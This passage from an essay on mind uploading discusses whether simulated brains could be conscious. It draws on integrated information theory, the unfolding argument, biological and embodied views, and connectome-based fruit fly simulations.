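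Tononi and Koch compare the simulated brain to a simulated star, which doesn't bend the space around the computer. This resembles Searle's simulated rainstorm, except that IIT also specifies which property the computer lacks. A laptop with almost no Φ can consistently be used to calculate Φ, just as it can be used to calculate the mass of the sun. *Integrated information theory* (2026), a review of the theory, emphasises that having an algorithm for calculating Φ doesn't make consciousness an algorithm.

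Functionalists like Chalmers can accept much of this. The calculation of Φ starts from a table that lists units, their states and the probabilities that link them, but not what the units are made of. Chalmers's theory of implementation also distinguishes the two counters, since their parts follow different rules. But he thinks a computer running the right program has the simulated system's organisation as well as that of its own circuits. According to IIT, only the physical units that are most integrated count, and in Findlay and colleagues' computer these are not the simulated gates.

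IIT therefore rejects substrate independence if that means that a program can carry a mind from one machine to another. It can accept the weaker claim that any medium with the right organisation can be conscious, provided that the organisation is in the medium's own physical connections. *The Problem with Phi* reports that Tononi and Koch accept that an electronic device with connections and dynamics like a brain's would be conscious, while an emulation of the same brain on a conventional computer would not. On this view, some hardware could support consciousness, but it would take a separate argument to show that a particular subject's point of view could be transferred to it.

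### The patient with a computer in her head

The difference between hardware and software complicates the argument about replacing neurons. If each chip affects its neighbours exactly as the old neuron did, the patient's cause-effect structure might survive. But IIT also requires the units themselves to be integrated, and a chip that is a miniature conventional computer might fail that test. If surgeons instead replace a whole region of her cortex with a processor that simulates it, IIT implies that the experience this region supported will disappear or change drastically, even though her reports, like Joe's, will stay the same.

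In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Shanahan (2015) uses variations on this case to argue against the anti-functionalism of some IIT advocates, who have to accept the kind of mistake that Chalmers found incredible. Shanahan doesn't conclude that IIT is false or that functionalism is true, and thinks we have to wait for human-level AI before deciding whether to call it conscious.

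### The unfolding argument

In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues argued that a theory like IIT can't be tested. Their argument is based on a way of removing loops from a network. Take the three threshold units that switched a lamp on and off. Instead of letting them affect one another repeatedly, we could build a hundred copies in a row, with each copy sending signals only to the next. For a hundred steps the lamp would behave just as before, but no signal would ever return to where it came from. We can set out the argument like this:

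1. Scientists find out what a subject experiences from her reports and other behaviour.
2. For any looped system with positive Φ, there could be a one-way system with the same behaviour and a Φ of zero.
3. The two systems would give the same reports, but according to IIT only the looped one is conscious.
4. If we trust the reports of both, IIT is false. If we don't, no report can test what IIT implies about them.

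The 2019 paper on isomorphic zombies constructs a one-way system that matches a looped one state for state without being any larger, as our one-way counter does. This avoids the objection that the unfolded version of a brain would be too enormous to be realistic. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) attributes IIT's difficulty to the lack of any necessary link between the physical process that the theory picks out and what a system does.

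Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Thomas Andrillon and Andrew Haun replied that the argument takes behaviourism or functionalism for granted, and that a science of consciousness should begin with one's own experience. Suppose a researcher changes the connections in her own brain and notices that her visual field has shrunk. She doesn't need to infer this from her behaviour. But she has to remember and judge what she noticed before she can use it as evidence, and an unfolded copy of her would reach the same judgement. Doerig and two colleagues published a rejoinder about first-person experience in 2021.

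Another reply is that the problem affects other theories too. According to *Falsification and consciousness* (2020), if a theory's predictions are independent of the reports used to check them, someone can always imagine a substitute system that gives the same reports and falsifies the theory. If the predictions and reports are strictly dependent, nothing could falsify it. *No Substitute for Functionalism* (2020) defends functionalist theories against this argument. But a functional duplicate's reports don't support a functionalist theory, for the same reason that an emulation's claim to be conscious doesn't support one.

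I think the unfolding argument proves less than Doerig and colleagues claim, but it still matters for uploading. We can test IIT on humans, whose brains all have loops and whose reports we have ordinary reasons to trust. If the theory did well there, we could extend it to machines, as we extend other theories beyond the cases we have checked. But those tests couldn't rule out a rival theory that fitted the same human data and counted the unfolded system as conscious.

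### Evidence from human brains

The evidence so far is limited. Nobody can calculate Φ for a real brain, because the number of subsets and possible cuts is far too large, so researchers use substitutes such as the perturbational complexity index. To measure it, they stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse, record the electrical response and test how hard the recording is to compress. Mayner (2023), in *Integrated Information Theory*, reports that the index reliably distinguishes conscious from unconscious people across wakefulness, dreaming, dreamless sleep and several kinds of anaesthesia. This supports a link between consciousness and complex, integrated brain activity, but many functionalists would expect the same link.

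In 2025, the Cogitate Consortium published a test of IIT against global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions in advance. The researchers recorded brain activity in 256 people who looked at pictures for different lengths of time. As IIT predicted, some activity at the back of the cortex lasted as long as the picture did. But the researchers did not find the sustained synchrony between areas at the back that IIT's supporters had also predicted. Global workspace theory did no better, because the burst of activity it predicted when a picture disappeared was mostly missing. The experiment did not measure Φ or compare a brain with a simulation, so it could not confirm or refute what IIT implies about computers.

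### Between functionalism and the body

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* says that, according to IIT, consciousness depends on properties that are "neither computational nor distinctively biological". In 2026 Tononi co-wrote "Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be" in *Nature* with Block and the neuroscientist Anil Seth, but his position doesn't depend on Seth's view that only living systems are conscious. A functionalist could also move closer to IIT. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) proposes a functionalism that distinguishes looped systems from unfolded ones and lookup tables, and leaves open whether a stored-program computer can qualify.

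IIT is further from embodied views than its rejection of conscious software suggests. The body and the outside world can trigger states of the conscious network, but in IIT they are background conditions, not parts of the experience's physical basis. If Albantakis and colleagues are right about the back of the cortex, much of the brain is also a background condition. An engineer who accepted the theory might therefore try to rebuild only that region in dedicated hardware and leave the rest to conventional computers, provided that the artificial units could affect one another as the living ones do.

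## Whether the brain's organisation can be separated from its chemistry

Engineers would have to know everything that neurons do to one another to build artificial units that affect one another in the same way. Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons assumes that a silicon chip could do everything a neuron does. The philosopher Rosa Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, doubts this because she thinks that what neurons do depends on what they are made of. She allows that the same organisation might always bring the same experience, as the sufficiency claim holds. But she questions whether anything other than living tissue could have that organisation, as the medium claim requires.

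### What neurons do besides firing

Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that physically different creatures share some mental states. Cao thinks this is much less likely than it seemed in 1967. Carburettors and other standard examples of functional kinds have one simple job, which many materials can do. Neurons have many jobs, and a single molecule may be involved in several of them. ATP, for example, supplies cells with energy and also carries signals between neurons. Each extra job rules out more possible substitutes for the original material. Cao finds it plausible that no collection of green materials could do everything a brain does. If so, chemistry rules out a green duplicate, even though being greyish-pink is not one of the brain's functions.

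One of Cao's examples is nitric oxide. A typical neurotransmitter crosses a narrow gap to a receptor on the next cell, but nitric oxide passes through cell membranes, so a neuron can use it to affect cells with which it has no synapse. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth reports Cao's point that a silicon replacement would have to detect the gas at an infeasible number of places. Cells other than neurons also matter. Cao cites evidence that astrocytes, support cells in the nervous system, directly control fruit flies' startle responses.

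Some spikes may serve a neuron's own survival more than signalling. Neurons make ATP from a related molecule, ADP, and a quiet neuron uses so little ATP that ADP runs short and production stalls. In other types of cell, electrons then escape and form reactive oxygen species, which can be toxic. Chintaluri and Vogels (2023), in *Metabolically regulated spiking could serve neuronal energy homeostasis*, propose that neurons prevent this by firing, which uses up the surplus ATP. In one of their models, a neuron's metabolic signal is the level of reactive oxygen species multiplied by the difference between its ATP level and the level at which those species are scarcest. The neuron fires without any input if this signal is above one threshold, and if it is below another, the neuron stays silent even when its neighbours excite it.

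Seth cites this study as showing that some spikes protect neurons, and infers that spiking cannot be separated from metabolism. But Chintaluri and Vogels present this protective role as a hypothesis, supported by models and indirect evidence. They suggest testing it by silencing spontaneously active neurons and checking whether more of them die. They also added the metabolic signal to a network of 10,000 simulated neurons, which could then stay active without outside input. So a computer can represent the influence of metabolism on firing, although the simulated spikes do not protect real cells.

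In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) emphasises the electrical rhythms that spread across whole regions of the brain. These rhythms depend largely on ion movements too weak to trigger a spike. He describes an experiment in which Martyna Grabowska and colleagues showed fruit flies a large object and a small one, flickering at different rates. Flies usually prefer the larger object, and their brain activity matched its flicker. After the experimenters used a reward circuit to make the smaller object more attractive, a faster rhythm in the flies' brains synchronised with its flicker instead.

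This connects the rhythm with attention, but doesn't show that the fly experiences anything or that the electrical activity is more than a by-product of neurons firing. Block has asked why the flicker of electric lights has no obvious effect on our experience if such rhythms matter so much to it. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question.

He also argues that no system can be a perfect functional duplicate of another, only similar to some degree. A chip might respond a millisecond later than the neuron it replaces, or let a few more ions through, and such differences will add up as surgeons replace more of the brain. He concludes that the argument about replacing neurons can't rely on the patient's organisation staying exactly the same.

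Chalmers replies that biological neurons are noisy, so a duplicate only has to do something the original might have done. Godfrey-Smith answers that neurons change whenever they work, so a small difference now affects how they respond later. That is true, but a single brain would also develop differently if its morning had gone slightly differently. These differences count against a duplicate only if they lead it to do things the original could not have done, and Godfrey-Smith doesn't claim to have shown that they would.

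### Adding the chemistry to the model

Functionalists can respond that whatever affects how a brain works is part of its organisation, and that an emulation should include it. For nitric oxide, this is not hard in principle. If c is the concentration of the gas at some point in the tissue, a simple rule for how it changes is:

∂c/∂t = D∇²c − kc + s

Here D measures how easily the gas spreads, ∇²c measures how the concentration at that point differs from the concentration around it, k is the rate at which the tissue removes the gas, and s is the rate at which nearby cells produce it. A program could divide the brain into small cubes and update c in each one. A brain of 1.2 litres contains about 1.2 trillion cubes 10 micrometres across, far fewer than its hundreds of trillions of synapses. The program might need smaller cubes, but the number of cubes alone doesn't make the task hopeless.

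This response works better for a scanned brain than for gradual replacement. In a computer, simulated gas only has to affect simulated cells, whereas a chip among living neurons would have to detect and release the real gas.

The more processes engineers add, the more computation the emulation needs. Cao points out that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond already takes an enormous amount.

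Adding detail also creates a philosophical problem. As Cao notes, a very fine-grained functionalism tends to restrict minds to creatures with our biology, which might exclude Putnam's octopus. Even a detailed model would not satisfy Godfrey-Smith, who thinks a conscious machine must really have the relevant physical patterns. He doesn't insist that it be alive or made of the same materials as we are.

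### When a higher level predicts itself

A functionalist who wants to stop adding detail at the level of neurons has to show that the brain has scale separation there, so that nothing finer matters. Seth describes one way to make this precise. Let X be the fine state of a system, such as the state of all its molecules, and let V be a coarse state that X determines, such as which neurons are firing. The coarse level is informationally closed if:

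I(V_next ; X_now | V_now) = 0

The left-hand side is the amount of information, in bits, that the present fine state adds about the next coarse state once we know the present coarse state. If it is zero, someone who knows which neurons are firing now could not improve her prediction of which will fire next by studying their molecules, though her prediction may still be uncertain. Seth also mentions causal closure, which concerns the effects of intervening on a system rather than observing it.

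Imagine two cells whose charge has four levels, and a meter that shows only whether the charge is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). At each step, the charge changes as follows:

| Charge now | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meter now | low | low | high | high |
| Cell A, next charge | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Cell A, next reading | high | high | low | low |
| Cell B, next charge | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Cell B, next reading | low | high | high | low |

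Each cell goes through all four levels before it repeats, so the levels are equally common. The information is our uncertainty about the next reading given the present one, minus the uncertainty that remains once we also know the exact charge.

In cell A, a low reading is always followed by a high one, and a high reading by a low one. The present reading leaves no uncertainty about the next, so the exact charge adds 0 − 0 = 0 bits of information and the meter's level is closed. In cell B, a low reading is followed by another low reading if the charge is at level 1, but by a high reading if it is at level 2. The present reading leaves even odds for the next, or one bit of uncertainty, which the exact charge removes. The charge adds 1 − 0 = 1 bit of information, so the meter's level is not closed.

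We can repair our description of cell B by including the previous reading. If the meter has just dropped from high to low, the charge is at level 1, and if it has been low twice in a row, the charge is at level 2. The last two readings therefore predict the next one perfectly. But this description has four states, so it is no simpler than the list of charges it was supposed to summarise. A functionalist who keeps adding chemistry to a model of the brain similarly risks ending up with a model no simpler than the chemistry itself.

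Conventional computers that work properly are closed at the level of their software because engineers design them that way. Seth suspects that brains did not evolve to be closed in this way. He suggests using measures of closure to test how far we can describe neural activity without the finer detail, but doesn't report a result for any brain. A complete test would be very difficult because it requires recordings at both levels. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) finds that no one has recorded individual spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, and that tracking the chemicals that modulate neurons is even harder.

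If firing turns out to be closed, engineers could leave out the molecules and still predict the firing as well as possible. Block could accept this and still hold that experience depends on the molecules. If firing is not closed, the medium claim could still be true at a finer level, provided some other material can have the same organisation at that level.

### Computation that dies with its hardware

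Ordinary software does not depend on any particular machine. We can copy a program to a new laptop, throw the old one away and get the same results. This works because computers constantly correct errors, so that a 1 stays a 1, but the correction takes energy. Mortal computation, a concept that Seth takes from Hinton (2022) and from Ororbia and Friston (2023), cannot be separated from its hardware. Seth argues that brains use too little energy to be correcting so many errors, so if they compute at all, their computations are probably mortal. He adds that Kleiner (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by a proof-based method. The argument interests Seth because even someone who thinks the mind is computational could accept it.

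Adrian Thompson's experiments in the 1990s show how a computation can come to depend on its hardware. He used a genetic algorithm to design circuits for reconfigurable chips. The algorithm makes random variations, keeps the ones that work best and varies those again. According to Seth, some of the resulting circuits exploited the distances between components and the chip's power supply, so they worked only in a precise layout. Others depended on the temperature of the room, which Thompson tried to overcome by optimising his chips in fridges set to different temperatures. A diagram of the connections between components would have left out part of what made these circuits work.

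A brain may be like this, since natural selection also keeps whatever works. But the example of the fridges gives a reason to doubt this. A circuit selected under varying conditions has to cope with them, and brains have to keep working while their temperature, chemistry and individual molecules change. Cao quotes a related point from Mazviita Chirimuuta, that living, metabolising cells may be crucial to what a nervous system does, and yet the important patterns may survive constant lower-level changes, as a tornado keeps its shape. Cao is less confident than Chirimuuta that such patterns would allow a brain's functions to occur in other materials.

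The appeal to energy gives us a reason to think that brains don't work like conventional computers, but an inefficient machine might still be able to do what an efficient one does. Seth replies that a digital simulation of a mortal computation would be a different computation and might not be exact. Whether the difference matters depends on whether simulating a brain is more like simulating a storm or simulating a calculator.

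### The fruit fly's brain in a computer

Researchers have begun to test how much they can predict from a brain's wiring alone. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons of an adult fruit fly from its connectome, a map of neurons and synapses made from electron microscope images. Each model neuron rests at −52 millivolts. Incoming spikes raise or lower its voltage according to the number of synapses involved, and the voltage drifts back towards rest. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. The only free parameter was the strength of a single synapse.

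When Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread to MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, the tube it feeds through. At a given level of stimulation, this happened in every simulation with the real connectome, but in only 1 of 100 simulations after they shuffled the connection strengths. They then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time. The model had predicted that 11 of these types would activate MN9 and the other 95 would not. Flies extended the proboscis in response to 10 of the 11 types, but only 4 of the 95.

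This is impressive for such a simple model, and it supports the view that a model can leave out most of a neuron's chemistry and still predict a particular reflex. Cao expects such successes because a narrow task depends on fewer of a brain's properties than a whole mental life does.

The model gave no role to a type of neuron called Usnea, which strongly affects feeding in living flies. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea uses neuropeptides, small proteins that can alter the activity of other neurons. When they disrupted a gene needed to process neuropeptides in these cells, feeding changed much as it did when they silenced the cells. The model did not include neuromodulation and, as Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* notes, it also ignored differences in the shapes of cells. Its neurons were all silent until something excited them, so it could not show the effect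 of inhibiting a neuron that is normally active.

### Giving the fly a body

In March 2026, the company Eon Systems attracted wide attention with a virtual fly whose simulated brain controlled a simulated body. In *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the company called it "very much a work-in-progress". The neuroscience news site The Transmitter reports that Eon combined a fly connectome with existing models of the fly's body and part of its visual system, and connected them using deep reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and error. Such training can produce realistic behaviour from an unrealistic model. Carboncopies makes a similar criticism and argues that researchers must compare the activity inside the simulated brain with activity in a real one before they call the simulation an emulation.

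*The cyborg fly*, a preprint by Muñoz Arias (2026), tried to isolate what the wiring contributes. He simulated the brain and nerve cord of a female fly (155,858 neurons) and of a male (166,700). Both networks extended the proboscis when sugar touched its tip, and both resisted when something pushed a leg joint. The leg reflex persisted under 39 of 40 changes to the simulated muscles and motors that moved the legs. But neither network could stand, walk on six legs or fly stably. Muñoz Arias had to add separate walking and flight controllers, which the networks could command.

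He also shuffled the connections in several ways. When he exchanged the partners of neurons within the same cell type, sugar still activated MN9, but when he kept the partners and shuffled the numbers of synapses, the response almost disappeared. At least for this reflex, a coarser description than the exact wiring diagram is enough, as long as it includes connection strengths. Sugar under the feet, which makes real flies extend the proboscis, had no such effect in either network.

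Missing chemistry is only one possible explanation for the failures. The model left out neuromodulation, learning and most of the direct electrical connections between neurons, but Muñoz Arias mentions other factors that may be responsible, including that synapse counts are a poor guide to connection strength and that the simulated body moves differently from a real one.

The successes can also mislead. He rebuilt a fly from another study that had seemed to use its connectome to navigate by smell, and found that a handwritten steering rule was responsible for most of the navigation. The network supplied only a single number, which the rule used to determine whether the smell was attractive. When he fixed that number, the fly found an average of 23.5 of 32 food sources with the intact network and 22.9 with a shuffled one.

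### Larger brains

Researchers don't yet have the maps for larger animals. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain that Zanichelli and colleagues describe is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex containing about 120,000 neurons. In a human sample of similar size, people had fully checked the tracing of only 104 neurons out of roughly 16,000 identified cells.

A simulation can still have as many neurons as a human brain. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes one from 2024, in which researchers at Fudan University ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. It covered about five minutes of brain time at 1/120 of normal speed. But it did not reproduce any particular person's organisation. The researchers had to guess the connections from a scan of one author's brain, at a resolution a million times coarser than the width of a cell, and they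 gave each neuron a fifth to a tenth of the usual number of synapses.

Zanichelli and colleagues consider it an open question which biological details a faithful emulation needs. They propose to answer it in small animals, by recording each individual's activity, wiring and molecules and then finding out which details a model can omit. This would test the medium claim much better than arguing from general principles about whether neurons are too complicated to copy.

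### Behaviour and experience

Even a simulated fly that behaved perfectly would not settle whether the brain's organisation is sufficient for consciousness. Shiu and colleagues tested whether a fly would extend its proboscis, not whether it experiences the taste of sugar, and functionalists and their opponents can agree about which neurons cause that movement. Zanichelli and colleagues deliberately exclude consciousness from their report.

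Researchers could also check whether a model reproduces the rhythms that Grabowska and colleagues found in attentive flies. If it did, a functionalist might take this as evidence that the model has a point of view. Godfrey-Smith would ask whether the computer had the rhythms itself or only contained numbers describing them.

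## Embodied and biological views of consciousness

The simulated flies needed simulated bodies before their brains could do anything. Many philosophers and biologists think a body is just as important for experience, but they mean different things by this. What an upload would need to have experiences depends on which of them is right.

### What the body might contribute

The body causes changes in experience. Low blood sugar makes people irritable, and a racing heart can intensify fear. If this is the body's only role in experience, anything that sends the brain the same signals can replace it. An emulation of a woman's brain could then feel hungry even though the computer needed no food, because a program would supply the signals that her stomach and blood used to send.

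Embodied views go further, and one of them holds that the acting body is part of what realises experience. On this view, an animal sees with its eyes, neck and brain together. An upload would then need a body that it could move and sense with, though not necessarily its old body or one made of flesh. Supporters disagree about whether a virtual body would be enough.

Biological naturalists, in Seth's sense of the term, hold that only living systems can be conscious. If they are right, a robot that walked and saw as well as a person would have no experience unless it was also alive. To transfer someone's point of view, engineers would have to build something alive and give it the organisation that matters. Biological naturalists need not think that consciousness requires an acting body. Seth mentions brain organoids as a test case. These small pieces of neural tissue, grown in dishes, are alive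 but typically have no body or surroundings to deal with.

### The lived body

In *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945), the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty described the lived body, meaning the body as people experience it before they study it as an object. A woman reaching for a cup attends to the cup, and her hand goes there without her having to locate it first. One of Merleau-Ponty's examples is a blind man's stick. Once the man is used to the stick, he feels the kerb at its tip and no longer has to work out the kerb's position from the pressure on his palm. The stick is not alive, so the lived body can evidently include non-living things. A person might similarly come to live in an artificial limb, and perhaps in a whole artificial body, though the blind man already had a living body when he learned to use the stick.

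The psychiatrist and philosopher Thomas Fuchs builds on Merleau-Ponty. *In Defense of the Human Person* (Fuchs, 2019) distinguishes the body as a subject lives it (*Leib*) from the body as an object that a doctor can examine (*Körper*). Fuchs regards them as two aspects of a single process, the life of the organism. The brain is necessary for this process, but he denies that it produces the mind by itself. Similarly, blood cannot circulate without a heart, but the circulation is not located in the heart. He calls the brain a mediating organ because it connects the organism with its surroundings and the parts of the organism with one another.

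Fuchs concludes that uploading is impossible in principle. The first of his two reasons is that engineers can copy only information, which has meaning only for a subject. A functionalist can agree that a brain scan stored on a disk has no point of view, because she thinks a subject exists only while the functional organisation is running. She still has to show that running it is enough to produce a subject, but Fuchs's point about stored information doesn't rule that out.

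His other reason is that consciousness depends on continuous interaction between brain, body and environment. Regulating the body produces a constant background feeling of being alive, and perception depends on loops of sensing and moving. This is a good reason to give an upload a body. But to rule out uploading, he must also show that these interactions can't take place in another medium. He says that no algorithm could simulate them, which is hard to prove in advance. It would be safer to say that simulating them would not reproduce them, but that brings back the dispute about storms and calculators.

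The abstract of *Functional body and sentient body* also distinguishes a weak embodiment thesis, on which mental states depend on a body that moves and acts, from a strong one, on which that body must also feel. The paper defends the strong thesis on the basis of phenomenology, the study of experience from the first-person point of view. Engineers know roughly how to build a body that moves and acts, but they can't use the strong thesis as a guide because whether an artificial body would feel is the question they are trying to answer.

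### Organisms that produce themselves

Enactivists such as Francisco Varela and Evan Thompson start from biology. In the 1970s Varela and Humberto Maturana introduced the term "autopoiesis", or self-production, for what they thought distinguished living systems. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that regenerates its own parts and maintains a boundary with its surroundings. A cell does this, but a car factory doesn't, because it produces cars rather than its own parts.

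Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe illustrated the idea in 1974 with a computer model of particles moving on a grid. A catalyst (K) turns two particles of substrate (S) into a link (L), and links eventually decay:

2S + K → L + K

L → 2S

Links can join into a chain that closes around the catalyst. The substrate can pass through the chain, but the catalyst can't, so it stays inside and makes new links there. These can fill the gaps left when old links decay.

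Enactivists add that a self-producing system makes sense of its surroundings. Thompson's example is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. Sugar would have the same chemical structure if there were no bacteria, but it is food only for something that needs it to stay alive. On this view, things matter to an organism because it could fall apart. A desktop computer that models a bacterium does not need sugar to keep running.

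The 1974 model also shows why self-production doesn't settle the dispute with functionalism. The definition of self-production specifies processes and their relations but no particular chemicals, so a functionalist could add this kind of organisation to her list of what a mind requires. An enactivist would reply that the grid only represents self-production, since nothing in its pattern of links repairs a memory chip that fails. To satisfy the enactivist, engineers would need to build a machine that maintained its own material parts.

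Even real self-production may not be enough for experience. A bacterium maintains itself, but many people doubt that it experiences anything. Enactivists may have explained how something can be good or bad for an organism without explaining how it comes to feel good or bad.

### The vat argument

In a familiar thought experiment, surgeons remove a brain, keep it alive in a vat and connect its nerves to a computer that stimulates them exactly as the body used to. Most people who imagine this assume that the brain's experience would continue unchanged. Cosmelli and Thompson (2010), in *Embodiment or Envatment?*, try to describe the vat in enough detail for it to work. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

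1. What a living brain needs from moment to moment depends on its own activity.
2. The vat can meet these needs only if the brain and the vat regulate each other.
3. To give the brain normal experiences, the vat must also adjust the sensory signals to the brain's attempts to move.
4. A system that does all this is a substitute body.
5. What suffices for experience is therefore the brain together with this body, and not the brain alone.

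The first two steps rest on ordinary physiology. The brain has about 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of the energy the body gets from oxygen. When neurons in one area become more active, the vessels there must deliver more blood. The brain also helps to control its own fuel supply by triggering the release of cortisol and adrenalin, which raise blood glucose, while muscle and fat take up less of it. A vat that pumped in nutrients at a fixed rate would therefore soon fail.

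The third step concerns action. If the brain sends a command to look left, the device attached to the optic nerve must change the signal in every fibre just as moving eyes would have. Muscles also do more than carry out the brain's commands. In work on feeding in the sea slug *Aplysia*, Vladimir Brezina and colleagues found that the muscles and the chemicals acting on them worked partly independently of the nervous system. Cosmelli and Thompson, who describe this work, doubt that a supercomputer could imitate all this by stimulating nerve endings, and think that the brain would need real sensors and muscles.

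Cosmelli and Thompson conclude that the vat and brain together would have to control the flow of matter and energy through themselves and regulate their own interactions with the outside world. They call this a null hypothesis, meaning that we should accept it until someone shows otherwise. The requirement about the outside world is the weakest part, because a good enough virtual world might respond to the brain's commands just as well, and the difficulty of programming one doesn't make it impossible.

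### Causes and constituents

Block argues that defenders of such views confuse what causes experience with what constitutes it. A piano tuner affects how a concert sounds without being part of the orchestra. Similarly, a brain may need a body that constantly responds to it, even if only the brain's activity constitutes the experience.

Cosmelli and Thompson reply that nobody has a clear way to draw this line in the biology of consciousness. They set out Block's distinction between a core realiser, the part of the brain's activity that distinguishes one conscious state from another, and a total realiser, which also includes whatever else must be in place for the state to occur. Even a total realiser in the brain needs background conditions, such as a blood supply. Cosmelli and Thompson argue that in a system with so many feedback loops, it isn't clear which parts belong in which category.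 Any change in the neurons also changes the blood, hormones and so on. If switching off experience required changing both the neurons and these other parts of the body, there might be no core realiser made of neurons alone.

They also suggest testing what we could remove from the body while preserving consciousness. The usual brain-in-a-vat story assumes that we could remove all of it without changing anything in the brain. If we couldn't, they think we would have reason to count the body as a constituent of consciousness. In *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, Thompson and Cosmelli (2012) frame the same issue as whether the body belongs to the "minimal realizing system" for experience.

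The test doesn't establish what Cosmelli and Thompson need it to. Brain activity can't continue without oxygen either, but this alone doesn't make the lungs part of anyone's experience of red. Stronger evidence would be a case in which someone's experience changed when her body changed, while her brain activity stayed exactly the same. Cosmelli and Thompson can't offer such a case because they argue that brain activity would change too.

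Timing also helps to distinguish what causes an experience from what constitutes it. After a flash of light, the extra blood flow in the visual cortex takes a second or more to build up, and people usually see the flash well before then. In his 2009 paper "Spreading the Joy?", the philosopher Andy Clark considered the more general argument that if conscious experience depends on very fast interactions, and the body is too slow to take part in them, then the body can only cause experience. This makes it less plausible that the body is a constituent of brief experiences, but it doesn't rule that out for moods and background feelings, which last longer.

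The vat argument is even weaker against uploading. A simulated neuron uses no glucose, so a computer running an emulation needs power and perhaps a simulation of how glucose affects firing, but not a circulatory system that responds to it. The argument shows that an upload would need something more like a body than a list of recorded sensations, but supporters of uploading have usually planned for one. To conclude that the new body must be alive, one would have to show that staying alive matters for experience in itself, not only because it keeps neurons working.

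### Clark's functional body

In *Pressing the Flesh*, Clark (2008) offers functionalists a way to accept much of what embodied theorists say by distinguishing two ideas in their work. The first is that the details of a human body make a contribution that no other body could make. The second, which he calls extended functionalism, is that the body is one part of a larger functional organisation that can also include notebooks, screens and other things in the world.

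In one experiment he discusses, Dana Ballard and colleagues asked people to copy a pattern of coloured blocks on a screen. People looked back at the pattern surprisingly often, sometimes both before and after picking up a single block. They seemed to remember only a block's colour or its position at any one time. When the experimenters changed a block's colour while people were looking elsewhere, they usually didn't notice. People looked back to get some of the information they would otherwise have had to remember, much as a computer fetches a value when it needs one.

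Clark then imagines an accountant, Ada, who solves problems by scanning columns of figures and writing intermediate results on paper. Adder, a snake-like creature, carries out the same steps by wriggling on a touch-sensitive surface. A third, Odder, does in his head some of what the others do with their surroundings. According to extended functionalism, all three can be in the same states as far as accounting is concerned, despite their different bodies.

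Clark thinks some experiences are closely tied to action. He asks us to imagine people who supposedly see the world upside down, but who climb mountains, plan routes and reach for things as well as we do, and are never surprised when they succeed. It is hard to make sense of how the world could really look upside down to them. In such cases, a disposition to act seems to be part of the experience. But he sees no reason to think creatures with the same experience must have the same overall shape.

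He ends by suggesting that, for the purposes of cognitive science, a body is whatever serves as the place where willed action begins and where sensing and acting meet, and lets a thinker use the world to simplify her problems. A virtual body could play this role, and so could one whose parts were scattered over several places.

If Clark is right, giving an upload a new body is an engineering problem. But his best examples are about solving problems and knowing one's way around, and it is unclear how much they show about experience. One can accept them without thinking that accounting feels the same to Ada and Adder. Enactivists will also object that Clark leaves out metabolism, which he treats as separable from the body's cognitive role. Stapleton, by contrast, argues in *Leaky Levels and the Case for Proper Embodiment* that at least some details of an organism's internal physiology matter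 fundamentally to cognition and consciousness. Stapleton argues that organisms use this physiology to reduce the computation they need, which blurs the line between an algorithm and the material that carries it out.

### Brains cut off from the body

Some patients have lost much of the connection between brain and body. In locked-in syndrome, usually caused by a stroke in the brainstem, people are awake and aware but can't speak or move their limbs. Most can still blink or move their eyes up and down, which is how the journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly* (1997). In 2011 Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues published a survey of members of a French association for people with the syndrome. Of the 168 people contacted, 65 gave usable answers, and 47 of those said they were happy and 18 unhappy. Those who replied may have been doing better than those who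 didn't, but everyone who replied clearly had experiences.

Consciousness therefore doesn't require much actual movement. An embodied theorist can reply that experience depends on dispositions to act, which a paralysed person may keep. Clark points out that this is one advantage of theories based on dispositions. This reply is reasonable for someone recently paralysed, but it is less clear what it means to have a disposition to reach for a cup when no signal could have moved the arm for twenty years.

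Locked-in patients still receive input from their bodies. They can usually hear and see, and many still feel touch. Their hearts and guts continue to send signals to the brain, and their blood carries hormones to it. The neurologist Antonio Damasio has suggested that some of these patients are calmer than expected because their emotions can no longer produce their full effects in the body. That would make the body an important cause of how they feel, but it would not show that the body is part of the feeling itself.

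To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes perform a hemispherotomy, cutting the connections between a diseased hemisphere, or a large part of it, and the rest of the nervous system. The isolated cortex stays in the skull and keeps its blood supply. The patient can speak and move using the other hemisphere, but nobody can ask the isolated side whether it experiences anything.

Michele Colombo and colleagues recorded the cortex's electrical activity in ten awake children before and after the operation, and published the results in *PLOS Biology* in 2025. After surgery, the isolated cortex produced prominent slow waves of fewer than two cycles per second. The researchers also measured how steeply the signal's power fell as its frequency rose. By this measure, activity on the isolated side resembled deep, non-REM sleep, while activity on the other side resembled ordinary wakefulness. The sleep-like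 pattern persisted for years.

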